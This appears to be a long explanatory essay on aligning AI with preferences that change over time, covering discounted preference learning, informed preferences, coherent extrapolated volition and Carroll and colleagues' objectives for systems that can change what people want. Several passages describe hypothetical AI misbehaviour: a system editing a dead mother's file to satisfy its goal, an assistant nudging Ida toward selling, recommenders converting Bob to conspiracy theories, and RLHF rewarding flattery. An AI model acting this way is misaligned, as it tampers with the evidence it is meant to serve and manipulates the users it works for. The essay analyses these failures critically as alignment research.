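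*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each response time. Averaging the weighted choices recovers the average difference in utility, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. In the family where keeping is worth 3 or −1, the relatives who want to keep the house would answer faster than those who want to sell. In the family next door, those who want to sell would answer faster, so the method could distinguish the families.

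They tested their method, which uses response times as well as choices, on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the direction of the participants' average preference. With samples of 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998 and choices alone about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. The improvement was small because choices alone already came close. The theory also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before answering. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, and researchers would first have to subtract the time spent reading two long replies. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* instead uses response times to help a reward model adapt when preferences shift.

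An accurate average doesn't show how much moral weight past selves should have. If Ida answered once in 2016 and once this year, averaging gives each answer half the weight.

### Conditions and meanings that comparisons leave out

Pooling answers loses differences in what people mean, as well as in how strongly they feel. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But respondents meant different things by truthfulness, so a reply that is truthful in one sense can fail in another. Some wanted all sides of a question, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed.

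Of the respondents who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. If the 207 people with a clear view each compared a human-sounding reply with a plain one and chose accordingly, 63% would pick the human-sounding one. The reward model would then score that reply a modest 0.54 higher, just as it would if everyone mildly preferred human-sounding replies.

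Many respondents also attached conditions. One said that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons can't capture such distinctions. That seems slightly too strong, because reward models take the prompt as input and could learn the exception from enough examples of users asking for it. But a person choosing between two replies never states the rule, so the model has to infer it. Similarly, if the dataset recorded only that Ida chose "keep" over "sell", it would omit the condition from a request to hold off selling until the roof was sound.

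The survey's percentages are rough. The replies averaged 40 words, and two people who independently coded a sample of them agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect).

### When old answers outvote new ones

Suppose a dataset compares reply A, which advises families to keep an inherited house, with reply B, which advises them to sell. It contains 900 old answers, 80% of them for A, and 100 new answers, 80% of them for B. A has 720 + 20 = 740 votes and B has 180 + 80 = 260. A reward model trained on all 1,000 answers gives A a 74% chance of being chosen, a score lead of about 1.05, although 80% of the new answers are for B. A stable population in which 26% prefer B would produce the same scores, so one cannot tell from the scores that opinion has changed.

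If each old answer has a weight of *w* and each new answer a weight of 1, A has a total of 720*w* + 20 and B has 180*w* + 80. B wins only if 540*w* is less than 60, so *w* must be below one ninth.

| Weight of an old answer | Weighted share for A | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 931 |
| 1/9 | 50% | 360 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 206 |
| 0 | 20% | 100 |

The last column shows the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard estimate of how many equally weighted answers would give the same precision.

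The threshold of one ninth is the ratio of new answers to old ones and has no moral significance. With 9,000 old answers, it would fall to one ninetieth. Pooling gives weight to answers, so a past preference counts for more if the system happened to record it more often. Pettigrew instead gives weight to selves, so a year in which someone said little can count as much as a year in which they said a lot.

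Without any discount, B needs 900 new answers to tie. If answers arrive at a steady rate, collecting them takes as long as collecting the old ones did. Pooling can therefore preserve old preferences for years after people have dropped them, though not permanently.

### Discounting answers by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, attach a date to every comparison and reduce its weight as it gets older. They fit the scores by minimising

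$$L(r) = \sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big)$$

For each comparison, $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ the winning reply, $a_i'$ the losing one and $t_i$ the time of the answer. *T* is the present, and σ converts a difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the formula becomes the ordinary undated one. With γ at 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. In the A and B example, B wins if the old answers are at least 43 steps older than the new ones.

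Non-Stationary DPO applies these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. A reply's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt.

Every score in the formula is a score at time *T*, so an old answer counts only as evidence of what people want now. Using the formula therefore means assuming that past preferences lapse.

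Son and colleagues make no assumption about the pattern of change, which may be sudden or gradual, but they assume a known limit on its total amount and enough new answers at every time step up to the present. They split the error into a part from limited data and a part from outdated data. Forgetting faster reduces the error from outdated data but leaves less data to learn from. In their theory, $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, where $B_T$ is the limit on total change and *d* is the number of parameters, so the model should forget faster when preferences change faster.

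For a simplified class of models, the shortfall in reward provably shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The usual rate when preferences don't change is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the upper bound on the shortfall therefore takes sixteen times as many answers instead of four times as many, although the actual shortfall can be smaller than the bound.

The experiments simulate drift using Llama-2-7b, a small language model from 2023. In one, the training answers shift over 100 time steps from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-Stationary DPO correctly predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates and 50% for guessing. In another, one reward model labels the data up to a certain date and a different one labels it afterwards. Non-Stationary DPO's lead over methods that ignored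 dates reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

Nobody changed their mind in any of these experiments. The "outdated" answers in the survey test came from Americans, whose views stayed the same throughout. The experiments show that discounting can follow a change in the data, but the method treats a change in who is answering the same as a change in what people want.

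Later methods discount old data more selectively. *PEARL* deals with populations in which only some users' preferences drift, where a uniform discount would also discard good information about users whose preferences are stable. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies simpler systems that choose repeatedly among a few actions. Its method estimates how fast conditions have been changing and adjusts each old observation to the present before down-weighting it. It can also reuse data from an earlier period when that period's conditions return.

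### The price of forgetting

Discounting leaves less data to learn from. If answers arrive at a steady rate and γ is 0.95 per day, the effective amount of data never exceeds 39 days' worth, even with ten years of answers on file. In the example of A and B, dropping the old answers gives the right winner but leaves only 100 answers, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

It also gives passing moods more influence. With the same daily discount, the last seven days carry 30% of the weight. If Ida quarrels with Tom and spends a week telling the assistant to keep the house, those answers prevail even if 70% of her earlier ones favoured selling. Raising γ to 0.999 cuts that week's share to under 1%. But if she then changes her mind completely and permanently, her new answers take nearly two years to outweigh the old ones, compared with two weeks at 0.95.

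The newest answer is not always the best informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually give feedback during the conversation, before they have seen how the advice turned out. To tell a passing mood from a lasting change in preference, researchers have to ask the same people again over time, as in the kidney-allocation study in *Moral Change or Noise?*.

### Records that nobody can renew

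The guarantee for Non-Stationary DPO requires fresh answers at every time step, but Ida's mother gave her last answer in 2023. If the assistant pools her records with her children's, the discount factor γ gradually removes her influence. If γ is 0.95 a year, her note keeps 28% of its weight after 25 years. If it is 0.95 a month, her note keeps under 5% after five years. Engineers would choose γ to predict the preferences of the living, but it would also determine how much weight the preferences of the dead keep from one generation to the next. Philosophers have been debating that question on different grounds.

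If the assistant instead models the mother separately, discounting never removes her preferences. All her records lose weight at the same rate, so their relative weights stay as they were on the day she died. With a daily discount of 0.95, the last week of her life permanently keeps 30% of the weight, even if she was confused or in pain. If she had recovered, later answers would have diluted that week.

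Methods for recovering strength of feeling don't help unless someone collected the right data while she was alive. Nobody can now ask her to repeat a comparison, rank three options or give timed answers. Her note doesn't contain a comparison either. She asked for the house to stay in the family, but she didn't say whether she would rather let it to tenants than sell it to a cousin. Someone has to turn the note into pairs of options, and that person's interpretation enters the data as if it were her answer.

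Adjusting old records to the present is also risky. A system would have to estimate the change from people who are still answering and apply it to her. If her children have become keener on selling, the adjustment moves her recorded preference the same way, and no later answer from her can show that it is wrong. The recorded preferences of dead people would end up following public opinion. The records are also a biased sample, because they come mostly from people who could write and whose papers someone kept. The admissions chatbot had a similar problem with its well-off users, but its developers could ask poorer students.

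A system that acts on texts may also be able to change them. If its goal is to fulfil whatever wishes the mother's file contains, it could easily succeed by editing the file to say that she wanted the house sold. The goal should instead refer to what she wanted when she wrote the note, with the file serving only as evidence. Editing the file wouldn't change what she had wanted, so it wouldn't help the system meet its goal.

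Training a system to have that goal is harder than describing it. A system aimed at the file and one aimed at the mother's wishes behave identically until they can edit the file, so ordinary training data can't distinguish them. Keeping a copy out of the system's reach protects the wording, but the system could still influence which other letters survive or how people interpret "family". A living user can complain that an assistant has misunderstood them, but Ida and Tom, who wants to sell, would have to do that for the mother.

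## Telling a change of values from learning, noise and manipulation

Suppose the assistant asks Ida about the house again this year, and she chooses to sell. A method that discounts old answers will move towards the new one, whatever the reason her answer changed. She may have learned that the roof needs replacing, or misread the question. Someone, perhaps the assistant itself, may have worn her down. Or she may have stopped caring about the place where she grew up.

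| Source of the new answer | Treatment it seems to call for |
|---|---|
| New information | Use the new answer, and assume she would have given it earlier had she known |
| Random error | Ask again and average the answers |
| Undue influence | Set the new answer aside |
| A change of values | Disputed |

The argument over whether past preferences persist is about the last row, but the rows overlap. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report that correcting students' mistaken theories about education changes what they want from it. The correction gives students new information, but a teacher who chooses which mistakes to correct also influences them. Kanwal and Tran also cite experiments in which people like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. This error is systematic, so asking again in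 the same words would repeat it.

A change in behaviour can also come before a change in preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people often come to prefer what they are already doing. If the assistant makes a sale easy to arrange and a tenancy tedious, Ida may start arranging a sale because it is easier and end up wanting to sell.

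We can't tell from her choices alone which of these happened. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can infer from observation both a person's preferences and rationality without making normative assumptions. Ida may have changed her mind and chosen well both times, or she may have wanted to sell all along and chosen badly in 2016. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it can't even rule out that people consistently choose the opposite of what they want.

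### Asking the same question ten times

Random error should be the easiest source to identify, because researchers can repeat a question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
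- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the organ
- expected working hours afterwards
- obesity level
- drinking before diagnosis
- past violent crimes

Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the pairs. Anyone who completed all five sessions judged each of these pairs ten times. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who had at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

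The first measure, response stability, is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated pair that match their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

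Like the Bradley–Terry model, this measure does not account for the order of the answers. A participant who picks patient A five times and then patient B five times scores 0.5, the same as one who alternates between them.

The second measure, model stability, is better suited to finding lasting change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs and calculated

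$$MS = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

averaged over random sets of pairs. Here $p_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree and $p_{exp}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.7. Even a person with fixed values would score below 1, because 60 answers can't determine a model exactly. But this imprecision has no obvious reason to grow with the time between sessions, so falling agreement over longer gaps is some evidence of real change. Agreement did fall, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

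The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure and looked at how each group's decisions developed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | Participants | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started by weighing more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
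| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many facts, but changed how much each one mattered |

AI models predicted the last group least accurately. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first. With one small language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers, the difference was only 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question must sometimes be wrong about a person whose answers vary.

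### Noise, fatigue or a clearer view

Participants reversed themselves more often on pairs that were difficult for them and when they weighed more facts, and to a lesser extent when they took longer to decide. The researchers conclude that the reversals are not just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same link for someone whose preferences never change. The closer two options are in score, the more often random error changes the choice. Fixed score gaps from 2.75 down to 1.39 would give reversal rates from about 6% to 20%, which covers the whole observed range.

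The last group presents a similar difficulty. The researchers report that a measure of shifts in the importance of each fact rose strongly from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall, even if the changes are random and cancel out. The group's high level of shift is more informative, but its members also decided faster than the third group, which suggests carelessness as much as changing values.

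The first two groups came to rely on fewer facts, and the researchers offer two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and saved effort, in which case a system should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have started out unsure of their views and worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. The choices fit both explanations equally well, so the researchers want future studies to collect people's reasons too.

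The reasons people give are also imperfect evidence. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings matched their choices least well in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because these people named more facts than they used. The difference was small and didn't show up clearly when participants ranked the facts instead.

The five sessions spanned about 201 hours on average, or just over eight days, so the study can't show how values change over ten years. The participants were also members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and the one-third of valid participants who kept returning may have been more careful than the others.

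Even so, the results suggest caution about a single reversed answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ida has really changed her mind, and that she gives an answer she doesn't mean 20% of the time. One new answer in favour of selling raises the probability of a real change to only 31%. Three in a row raise it to 88% if her errors are independent. If someone is pressuring her, her errors aren't independent, and she will give the same answer every time.

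### Informed preferences

Repeated questions also can't show whether a settled answer depends on a false belief. A designer can address this by aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer with better information and reasoning.

Suppose that in 2016 Ida would have given up to £50,000 to keep the house and thought the repairs would cost £10,000. They cost £60,000. This year she learns the real cost and chooses to sell. She would also have sold in 2016 if she had known, so her informed preference hasn't changed and there is no conflict between her past and present selves.

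Now suppose she would have given up £80,000 to keep the house in 2016 but only £20,000 today. Knowing the true figure, she would have kept the house then and would sell it now. The assistant's records contain the same two answers as before, but knowing the facts doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because they handle only changes that come from learning about the world or about one's own tastes. In those cases, a single underlying set of preferences remains for the system to aim at. A system that modelled how people reason might predict what they would conclude after more thought. But informed preferences can also change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, so asking which are better informed doesn't settle which should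 count. The same is true of someone who has adapted to oppressive surroundings by learning to want very little, since they may know all the relevant facts.

There is also no neutral way to specify the ideal conditions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a list of preferences doesn't specify what counts as full information, so designers have to bring in a standard from elsewhere. Franklin and colleagues trace that standard to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Theories of informed preference usually favour calm reflection without time pressure, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge at emotional moments. If Ida trusts what she feels in her old bedroom more than what she concludes at a desk, a system that uses only her conclusions at the desk favours the judgement she trusts less. Franklin and colleagues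 add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for balancing the two.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold an assistant to the standards of a good human assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, stay neutral when two options are hard to compare, help the user choose, and let their values change in acceptable ways. This is sensible advice for an assistant helping Ida, who, unlike her mother, can make the final decision herself. The proposal still needs an account of which changes are acceptable.

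### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious version of informed preferences in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as the objective for a "Friendly AI". LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the basic idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help should give him box B, because his decision was A but his volition, what he really wanted, was B.

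Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that a superintelligent AI do roughly what people alive today would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, had considered all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly, and had more self-control or more ability to modify themselves. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most people's would predictably agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. The proposal is meant only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with such a complicated target.

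These conditions deal with ignorance, poor reasoning and weak will, but they don't settle which values to start from. If Ida had been able to modify herself in 2016, when she felt strongly about the house, she might have made sure that she would never stop caring about it. With the same power today, she would have no reason to bring the attachment back. Unless extrapolating from her 2016 values and from her current values gives the same result, the designer still has to choose between them.

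If someone manipulated Ida, an extrapolated Ida would know about it and might reject the values it produced. But if the manipulation also changed her view of manipulation, the extrapolation starts from a person who doesn't object to being manipulated.

Arbital's wording covers "currently existing humans", so the dead count only if the living, on reflection, want them to. As with Wei Dai's frozen list, who is included depends on when the system starts. Ida's mother would have been included in 2022 but not in 2024. Where extrapolated people still disagree, as Ida and Tom might, their separate wishes don't give the system an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is far from clear how to put such an abstract principle into practice.

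### Informing the dead

Suppose a designer wants to include the dead anyway. Ida's mother asked for the house to stay in the family, but this year a surveyor finds that the ground is subsiding and nobody will be able to live there after 2030. What would she have wanted if she had known this?

The answer depends on why she wanted the house kept. If she wanted her grandchildren to have a home, she was in Fred's position, and selling the house to buy a safer one would give her what she wanted. If she wanted the family never to part with the garden where they scattered her husband's ashes, the subsidence makes no difference. She didn't give her reason in the note. The system could look at what similar people want, but their reasons may differ from hers.

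Other facts might have changed her values if she had lived to experience them. For example, she might have watched Tom struggle to pay his rent for three years and come to care less about the house. A system could give a simulated mother a report on Tom's finances, but as Paul argues about transformative experiences, people can't learn everything from a description that they would learn by living through something. The system could instead simulate the three years, but the longer the simulated life goes on, the more its outcome depends on what the designers put into it, and the less reason there is to treat that outcome as the wish of the woman who wrote the note.

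The 93 billion dead could block a reform or support it, depending on how far the system extrapolates their values. Imagine a man who died in 1400 and wanted his town to punish heretics for ever, partly because he thought that tolerating them caused plague. If the system corrects only his belief about plague, he loses one reason, but he still opposes toleration if he also thought heresy wrong in itself. If the system takes him through six centuries of later experience and argument, he may come to agree with the living, and his vote is then hard to distinguish from a modern person's.

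Researchers could test an extrapolation method on living people by withholding a fact, predicting how they will respond to it, and then revealing it. This could measure the method's error rate for the living, but probably not for the dead, who are missing many more facts and can't correct the prediction.

A study of advance care planning, in which people decide what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, suggests how unreliable an early statement can be. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored using AI agents for these decisions and recorded participants' preferences over five rounds of interaction. Their tolerance of pain was generally stable, but their concern about cost fluctuated more, especially after scenarios that involved money or dependence on others. Some participants revised their views on cost after the first round, so if they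 had died then, their instructions would not have reflected those later views. Nobody presented such scenarios to Ida's mother before she wrote her note, so she too might have revised it.

### Testing whether a change is legitimate

If better information can't settle every conflict, perhaps how a change came about can. The following case tests several proposals. Over three years, Ida often asks her assistant about money. Everything it tells her is true, but it always mentions what the house would sell for, and she gradually stops caring whether the family keeps it.

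In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. She suggests judging whether a change is legitimate by how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. In one of her examples, Daniel suspects there is something valuable in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and coercive persuasion on her. Finley becomes obsessed with it after a recommender system keeps showing jazz videos, and Ammann finds this last case ambiguous.

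Ida's case resembles Finley's. She started the conversations and could have ended them, but she didn't set out to change how she felt, and she could have resisted only if she had noticed what was happening. The test works less well for changes that nobody directs. If Ida had stopped minding because her mother's death changed how the house felt to her, she wouldn't have chosen the change or been able to stop it. Few people would call her new attitude illegitimate, so although self-direction may be a good sign, its absence doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

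Franklin and colleagues would also consult Ida's views about how her preferences should form, which they call preference-change preferences. They draw on Colburn's argument that hidden influence undermines autonomy because it keeps people from understanding why they want what they want. By this test, the assistant did wrong if Ida objects to repeated reminders of the price, or if she believes she reached her new view without them.

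But Ida's views about influence can change along with her views about the house. In 2016 she might have been horrified to think she would stop caring, whereas today she may be glad to be rid of the worry. Asking which of these attitudes she would prefer to have doesn't settle the matter, because her answer to that could have changed too. The requirement that people understand their preferences is also very strict. Many people couldn't say why they like the town they grew up in, even if nobody has manipulated them.

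Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which represent the reasons behind a preference as well as the preference itself. They take from philosophy the idea that a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Moral graph elicitation puts this idea into practice. A language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice, and participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another.

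Participants in one trial were asked how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion but, on reflection, came to focus on whether she could talk to trusted mentors. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. Fairness is a good reason to accept a collective decision, but it isn't evidence that the winning value is wiser.

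An interview with Ida might show that in 2016 she cared about having somewhere for the family to gather. If she now cares about the family staying close wherever they live, she can explain what her old value missed, and the change looks like an improvement. But she may simply have stopped caring. Parfit could outgrow his youthful wish to be a poet even if the wish contained no error, and a test that looks for improvement can't be used to assess changes like that. The test can also pass changes that it should fail, since Elsa would probably say that the cult had made her wiser. Edelman and colleagues list, as an open question, how to tell whether an AI that helps people think about their values is really helping or subtly manipulating them.

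Kanwal and Tran offer constraints that a system could, in principle, calculate. It shouldn't increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper commitments, or make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The person should also endorse the result when they look back on it, but, as with nudges, a manipulation that wins its victim over would pass. The remaining constraint limits how far the system can move someone's preferences:

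$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the system's way of acting, and $\pi_0$ is a baseline to compare it with. The function *d* measures the distance between the preferences expected under π and under $\pi_0$, and *B* is the total influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance at any one time.

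Suppose Ida's wish to keep the house starts with a strength of 8. With the assistant, it falls to 6, 4 and 2 over three years. Without any adviser, it would have fallen to 7, 6 and 5. The yearly distances are 1, 2 and 3, a total of 6, so the assistant breaks the rule if *B* is 5. Now suppose the baseline is a human financial adviser, with whom the strength would have fallen to 5.5, 3 and 0.5. The distances are then 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a total of 3, so the assistant passes even though it behaved the same way.

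Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context; for an educational system, it might be a human tutor. They also admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction or discrimination. If Ida cared so much about the house in 2016 only because her mother had made her feel guilty for years, a strict limit on the assistant's influence would protect the effects of that guilt.

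## Choosing an objective when the system can change what people want

A cap on influence restricts what Ida's assistant may do, but the assistant still needs a goal. Basing that goal on what Ida wants is a problem because the assistant's replies help determine what she will want later. Carroll and colleagues built a decision model for this situation, used it to compare eight goals, and found fault with all of them. Some reward influence that the person would have objected to beforehand, and others permit the system to do almost nothing.

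### A decision model in which the person changes too

Engineers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A fixed reward function scores each move, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. In a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), the reward function can change as well:

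$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, and Θ the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ covers the world and the person together, so one action can change either or both. If the assistant tells Ida what a neighbour's house sold for, θ may change while her own house stays the same. If it finds a tenant, the house changes, and she may feel differently about it too.

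A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how a person rates things, such as moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate these influences. For example, a method that assumes people choose well might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. However, under this definition a change in θ doesn't show whether Ida learned something, got tired or stopped caring, and those differences seem to matter for how a system should treat her new answer.

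Carroll and colleagues prove that making θ part of the state always recovers a single reward function if the state includes the whole history and the designer has already chosen an objective. Choosing that objective is the hard part, because Ida in 2016 and Ida today score the same sale differently, and the designer has to decide which score the system should use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

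In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his original state. His scores depend on which state he is in.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see this content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Bob the conspiracy theorist wants to see it even if he stops being one. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing the content is optimal under one of his reward functions and always showing it is optimal under the other.

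Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning typically add up clicks or other signs of engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. This resembles maximising real-time reward, in which the person's current self scores each step. The original Bob scores the first showing at −100, but by the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores every later showing at 100.

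| Number of steps | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Doing nothing is better than showing Bob the content over one or two steps. Over three or more, the best policy is to show him the content every time, and each further step increases its advantage over doing nothing by 90.

To accept this result and say that Bob is better off, a defender of real-time reward would have to show that his two selves use the same scale, because the total adds their scores. Pettigrew's difficulties with Aneri show how hard that is to establish. Adding the scores also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew the rule, he could protect himself by scoring the content at −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could then respond with a bigger number, and the two could keep raising their scores without limit.

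Real-time reward can even favour an action that every self opposes. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once the system has influenced them, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect what the selves agree on. Someone who takes the scores to measure well-being could reply that a person at 20 is doing much better than one at 5. But if the scores express what the person wants the system to do, neither self wants the influence.

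The numbers also leave out facts that affect the right answer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired again. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the recommender convert Bob. An objective that considers only states, scores and transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

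Averaging the selves' preferences, as Pettigrew proposes, doesn't separate the cases either. Suppose the original self has weight α and the current self has the rest. Each extra step of conversion is 110 worse than inaction for the original self and 90 better for the current self, so once α reaches 0.45, conversion doesn't raise the weighted average over any horizon. The same weight would also rule out the trainer's nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues agree that their description is incomplete, and a fuller model might include whatever makes the two cases different. But they doubt that designers could record every relevant fact for a system that handles all kinds of situations.

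### Eight objectives

In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that cognitive state θ gives to step *t*. The system maximises the expected total over *H* steps, numbered from 0 to *H* − 1. The policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Rationale | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Pays the system to make people easier to satisfy |
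| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Lets the system shape the only judge |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | If later preferences don't count, the system has no reason to change them | Can lock in the first preferences or push people away from them |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | Preferences that would have developed without the system are free of its influence | Gives no credit for improving on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
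| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, if preferences develop as they would under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | With influence ruled out, serving the current self is safe | Rules out helpful influence, often leaving only inaction |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system becomes less capable |
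| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One set of preferences, θ*, is the correct one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no self ranks below inaction | Influence is acceptable if every self gains or stays level | Often leaves only inaction |

These objectives treat past preferences differently. Real-time reward stops counting a preference as soon as the person drops it. Initial reward counts only a person's first preferences, even after they change. Final reward applies a person's last preferences to years when they wanted something else.

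Carroll and colleagues roughly match existing methods to the objectives. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward. They compare RLHF for language models to final reward because people judge answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF also resembles myopic reward when people judge each reply separately. Final reward gives the system even more freedom than real-time reward. Even with one step left, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts.

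### When the first preferences stay in charge

Initial reward scores the system using only the preferences Bob had at the start. It looks like the safest of these objectives because the system gains nothing by changing how he will score things later. Designers come close to using it when they learn a user's reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over long conversations. Carroll and colleagues show that it can go wrong in two opposite ways.

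One problem is lock-in, where the system holds a user's existing preferences in place. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. It will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers, it will convert him again over his objections. Similarly, if Charlie at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, a therapy chatbot could encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because a user whose preferences are locked in will state the same ones again. Feedback between people and AI systems can also produce lock-in across a population.

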